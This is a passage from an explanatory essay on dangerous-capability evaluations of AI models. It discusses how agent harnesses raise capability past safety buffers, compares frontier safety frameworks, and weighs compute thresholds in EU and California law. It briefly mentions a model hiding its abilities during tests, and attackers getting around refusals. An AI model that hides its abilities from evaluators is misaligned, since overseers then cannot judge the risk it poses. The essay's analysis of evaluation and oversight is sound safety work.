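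Davidson and colleagues' figure for an agent harness comes from LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), in which a model tries out actions, runs its code, reflects on failures and explores the most promising branches. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a basic prompt containing a few solved examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The harness also used about 80 times as much computation per problem. On a question-answering benchmark, they estimated that the gain was equivalent to about a 400-fold increase in training compute, but they based this on a trend line through only two points.

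The tenfold figure, which compares an elaborate search with an almost bare model from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and use tools, so an ordinary test today already includes much of what LATS added. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step helped newer models less than the older ones in their main analysis.

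The measure also fails when the bare model cannot do a task at all. One agent in the review planned chemical experiments and ran them by controlling laboratory equipment. No amount of extra training compute would let a model do that without a connection to the equipment, so the gain cannot be meaningfully calculated.

Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Training GPT-4 took an estimated $50 million of computing, so those shares would come to $500,000 and $5,000. Many organisations that could not afford to train a leading model can therefore afford to improve one.

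### How a tenfold gain uses up a buffer

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Suppose a model's test results correspond to one unit of effective compute and danger begins at eight units, so the developer has an eightfold buffer. If somebody then builds a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on the dangerous task, the model performs like one with ten units on that task. That is 25% past the danger level, although the model's weights have not changed since the test.

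The size of buffer a developer needs depends on how good the test harness was. Let B be the buffer, measured from the tested level. If the test harness had a gain of g₁ over the bare model and a later harness has a gain of g₂, the model crosses the danger level when

g₂ / g₁ > B

With a bare test, g₁ is 1, and a later gain of 10 exceeds a buffer of 8. If the test harness had a gain of 5, the later gain of 10 only doubles the model's effective compute, which would have to grow another fourfold to reach the danger level. A developer can therefore either elicit more capability in the test or leave a larger buffer.

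Choosing a number for B is difficult because nobody knows how gains combine. Two enhancements with gains of 3 each would give a combined gain of 9 if their effects multiplied, enough to use up the buffer, but they might overlap and give much less. Gains on one task are also weak evidence of gains on another. A harness that helps a model write short programs may do nothing for a biological task limited by laboratory skill.

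Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold buffer and gave 1% of compute as a figure for elicitation. The company replaced both with general requirements in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), specific methods went out of date and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

The company had also struggled to follow its own rule. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low. But Davidson and colleagues had estimated a roughly ninefold gain from step-by-step reasoning on some benchmarks with older models.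 A gain that large would exceed the sixfold buffer even without a new harness.

### What a failed attempt can prove

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with that harness, budget and number of attempts. Testers cannot try every possible harness, so testing alone cannot prove that a capability is absent. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's early scores on ARC-AGI-3 were far below what it could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

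A common reply is that safety does not require such a proof. If the people who would misuse a model can't get it to do something dangerous, it matters little that a perfect harness could. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this position and says testers should elicit as much capability as a motivated bad actor would, but acknowledges that the right amount of effort is still an open question.

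This makes the problem more manageable, because testers can gather evidence about what a particular kind of attacker could achieve. They still have to decide which attacker to consider. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that they record this choice before the test and let it determine how hard they try. If the attacker would already know how to do part of the task, testers can give the model hints for that part. Without hints, the model might fail at a step where the attacker needed no help, and the testers would wrongly conclude that it was useless to that attacker. The paper also warns that tests with a single session and a single user may underestimate what an organisation could do.

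Testers cannot match every attacker. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a state that could train a model further on its own secret database of software flaws. To account for this, the paper recommends setting the danger threshold conservatively, which leaves a buffer. It also recommends that independent reviewers read the records of individual test runs, and that testers fine-tune the model to check whether it is hiding abilities.

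Testing a model as well as one realistic attacker could is also not enough when there are many attackers. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1% chance of building a harness this year that brings out a dangerous ability in the model. A test team as good as any one of them will probably find nothing. But if the groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If that group publishes its code, the other 99 have the harness too. A sensible standard for testing is therefore the best harness anyone is likely to build while the model is in use, which is much more demanding than the best harness a typical attacker would build.

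Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) accepts that outsiders may put far more effort into elicitation than Google's own testers do, and therefore calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, because Google does not expect anyone else to try much harder than its own staff to speed up that research with its models. Google's own progress can therefore serve as evidence of what the models can do. This is reasonable, since its researchers have a strong incentive to get as much as they can out of a model. The same argument wouldn't work for biological weapons, because nobody at Google is trying to build them.

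Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### What the frameworks require

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Google's, version 3.1, dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in the EU and California. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach.

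The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses similar issues. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm.

| Text | Elicitation | Buffer | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Significant effort" to investigate risk, with no set standard | No stated buffer | A report every 3–6 months, or a significantly more capable model |
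| OpenAI | Best available harnesses and highest settings, with almost no refusals | Safety margins, with no number | A new frontier model, a major new agent or a significant change in deployment |
| Google | "Appropriate" harnesses and computation for the systems people are likely to build | Alert thresholds, with no number | A new frontier model, or a later version with a material gain in capability |
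| EU Code | State-of-the-art methods that at least match relevant attackers and expected use | A safety margin, with no number | A material change, including new tools or more computation in use, and regular updates for the most capable models |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most concrete elicitation standard. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker might find a way around refusals, and it adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. The standard also covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including important ones that only OpenAI's staff use. A new OpenAI harness could therefore lead to a new assessment even if it runs an old model.

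OpenAI has no numerical buffer, but says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. This works much like a buffer, because the safeguards begin before anyone has demonstrated the dangerous ability. How early they begin depends on how much doubt OpenAI's staff are willing to accept.

Google's alert thresholds are meant to warn when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model sets off an alert but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google shrink the buffer just when a model has entered it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises it for still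 relying on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic's earlier rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dealt more directly with harnesses. Testers had to consider what realistic attackers could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. A model was due for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in elicitation. Anthropic counted those improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. It also left "headroom" of unspecified size in case somebody modified or stole the model in the months after testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

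Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the grounds that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace of development. It also no longer lists required controls and instead requires strong arguments that a model is safe.

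The new policy has one advantage for catching capability that harnesses add later. Anthropic's regular risk reports cover every model it offers to the public, including old ones, so its staff have to reconsider each model at least every six months. They don't have to rerun the tests, though, and a lot can change in six months. Nvidia's perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games came only four weeks after Claude Opus 5's official result.

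Suppose an outside team published a harness that greatly raised a model's score on a test of dangerous skills. OpenAI promises to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed. Google may test more often if progress suggests that its buffer is too small. Anthropic would presumably discuss the result in its next report. None of the three specifies how large a gain from an outside harness would require a new test, or how soon it would have to be run.

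The EU Code comes closer to allowing for capability added later. A company that signs it must update its report on a model when it has reason to think that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include access to additional tools and more computation for producing answers, both of which a harness can supply. The safety margin the Code requires must also allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. But the company itself decides, at least initially, whether a change is large enough to matter.

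### How outside reviewers scored the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

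Safety margins are part of risk analysis and evaluation, the area in which companies set their thresholds. The median score there was 17%, and a company combining the best practices would have scored only 39%, the lowest combined score of the four areas. Risk treatment includes checking models against the thresholds over time. The median score in that area was 21%, and the combined score would have been 54%. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies may need new protections when harnesses improve, even if a model's own capabilities stay the same.

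These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite and Google's latest version, so Anthropic earned first place with a policy it has since replaced. Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since September 2023, and Google DeepMind lists four since May 2024.

Vague wording matters more now that some of these promises have legal force. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that promised a sixfold buffer and left a fourfold one would clearly have broken its promise, but it is hard to prove that a company failed to use "appropriate"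 scaffolding. Unless regulators set minimum standards, the law may therefore discourage the specific commitments that would be most useful to outsiders.

### Why compute thresholds miss the harness

Both the EU and California use training compute to decide which models their strictest rules cover. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations and counts compute used for later fine-tuning toward it.

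Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Someone then builds a harness with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 for a dangerous task. On that task, the model now performs like one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times the threshold. The total counted under the law is still 8 × 10²⁴, because writing a harness involves no training. Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original training compute would raise the total only to 8.08 × 10²⁴.

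These totals also exclude computation that a model uses after training, so they don't reflect the effect that larger token budgets had in AISI's cyber tests.

People who build a harness usually don't take on the model developer's duties either. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most of the fine-tuning in the 2023 review used less than a thirtieth of that amount.

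The European Commission can designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing systemic risk, and the criteria it may consider include the model's performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use. But officials first have to learn that a harness has made the model more capable. They would be acting case by case, possibly after the harness was already in wide use.

### Reasons to keep them

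A compute threshold has practical advantages over a capability test. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, so the company and the regulator know in advance which rules will apply. The figure doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark, and it is hard to lower without giving up performance. The threshold also exempts most small companies and university groups, which cannot afford training on that scale.

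Training compute also gives a reasonable first estimate of general ability. Davidson and colleagues note that more training tends to improve performance on many kinds of task, while an enhancement often helps with only a few. Many enhancements also work only once a model is large enough, and the two weaker models that Lehmann and Vahdati tested gained nothing from Sol's harnesses. Large models are therefore a sensible place to look for hidden ability, but GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 in LATS, so smaller models are worth checking too.

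A compute threshold misses the effect of a harness, but this matters less if the threshold only decides who has to run tests. A model above the EU threshold falls under rules that require strong elicitation and a safety margin, and those rules take the harness into account. The threshold is a problem mainly when people treat a model below it as safe, or when a developer reaches similar performance with less compute and so avoids the tests.

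### Rules for deployed systems

Laws could instead regulate the whole system that people use, including the model, its tools, its permissions and its token budget. The AI Act already does this for certain high-risk uses, such as hiring. A rule aimed at dangerous capabilities could require a company to retest its product when it adds a powerful tool, greatly increases the token budget or moves from one agent to several.

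Such a rule would have covered many of the changes that mattered most in the experiments described earlier, including better memory on ARC-AGI-3 and the division of work that made the sepsis teams less safe. It would also put the duty on the company that made the change. That company knows when it has connected a model to a hospital's records or a bank's payment system, while the model's developer can't foresee every product that customers will build.

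Deciding which changes require a test would be difficult. Several popular coding harnesses have more than ten releases a week. A full run of AISI's 71 cyber tasks costs about $3,550, so testing 15 releases a week would cost about $2.8 million a year. A large AI company could pay that, but the volunteers behind an open-source harness could not. A set of 71 tasks would also miss most small changes in ability. Regulators would probably have to exempt routine updates and accept that a harmless-looking one will occasionally matter, as happened with Qwen Code.

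Companies that build on somebody else's model also lack the access needed for some tests. OpenAI can test a version of its model that rarely refuses, while its customers usually get only the public version. If that version refuses a dangerous request, the customer can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. It would make more sense for developers to test for dangerous abilities in the strongest harnesses available, and for companies that deploy products to test whether their own tools, permissions and teams of agents make the model behave less safely. Developers would then need to tell those companies which harnesses and budgets their tests had covered.

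Neither kind of rule does much to stop an attacker who runs downloaded weights in a private harness. Nobody can recall those weights, so before release the developer of an open model has to set a buffer that allows for every harness people will build for as long as they keep copies.
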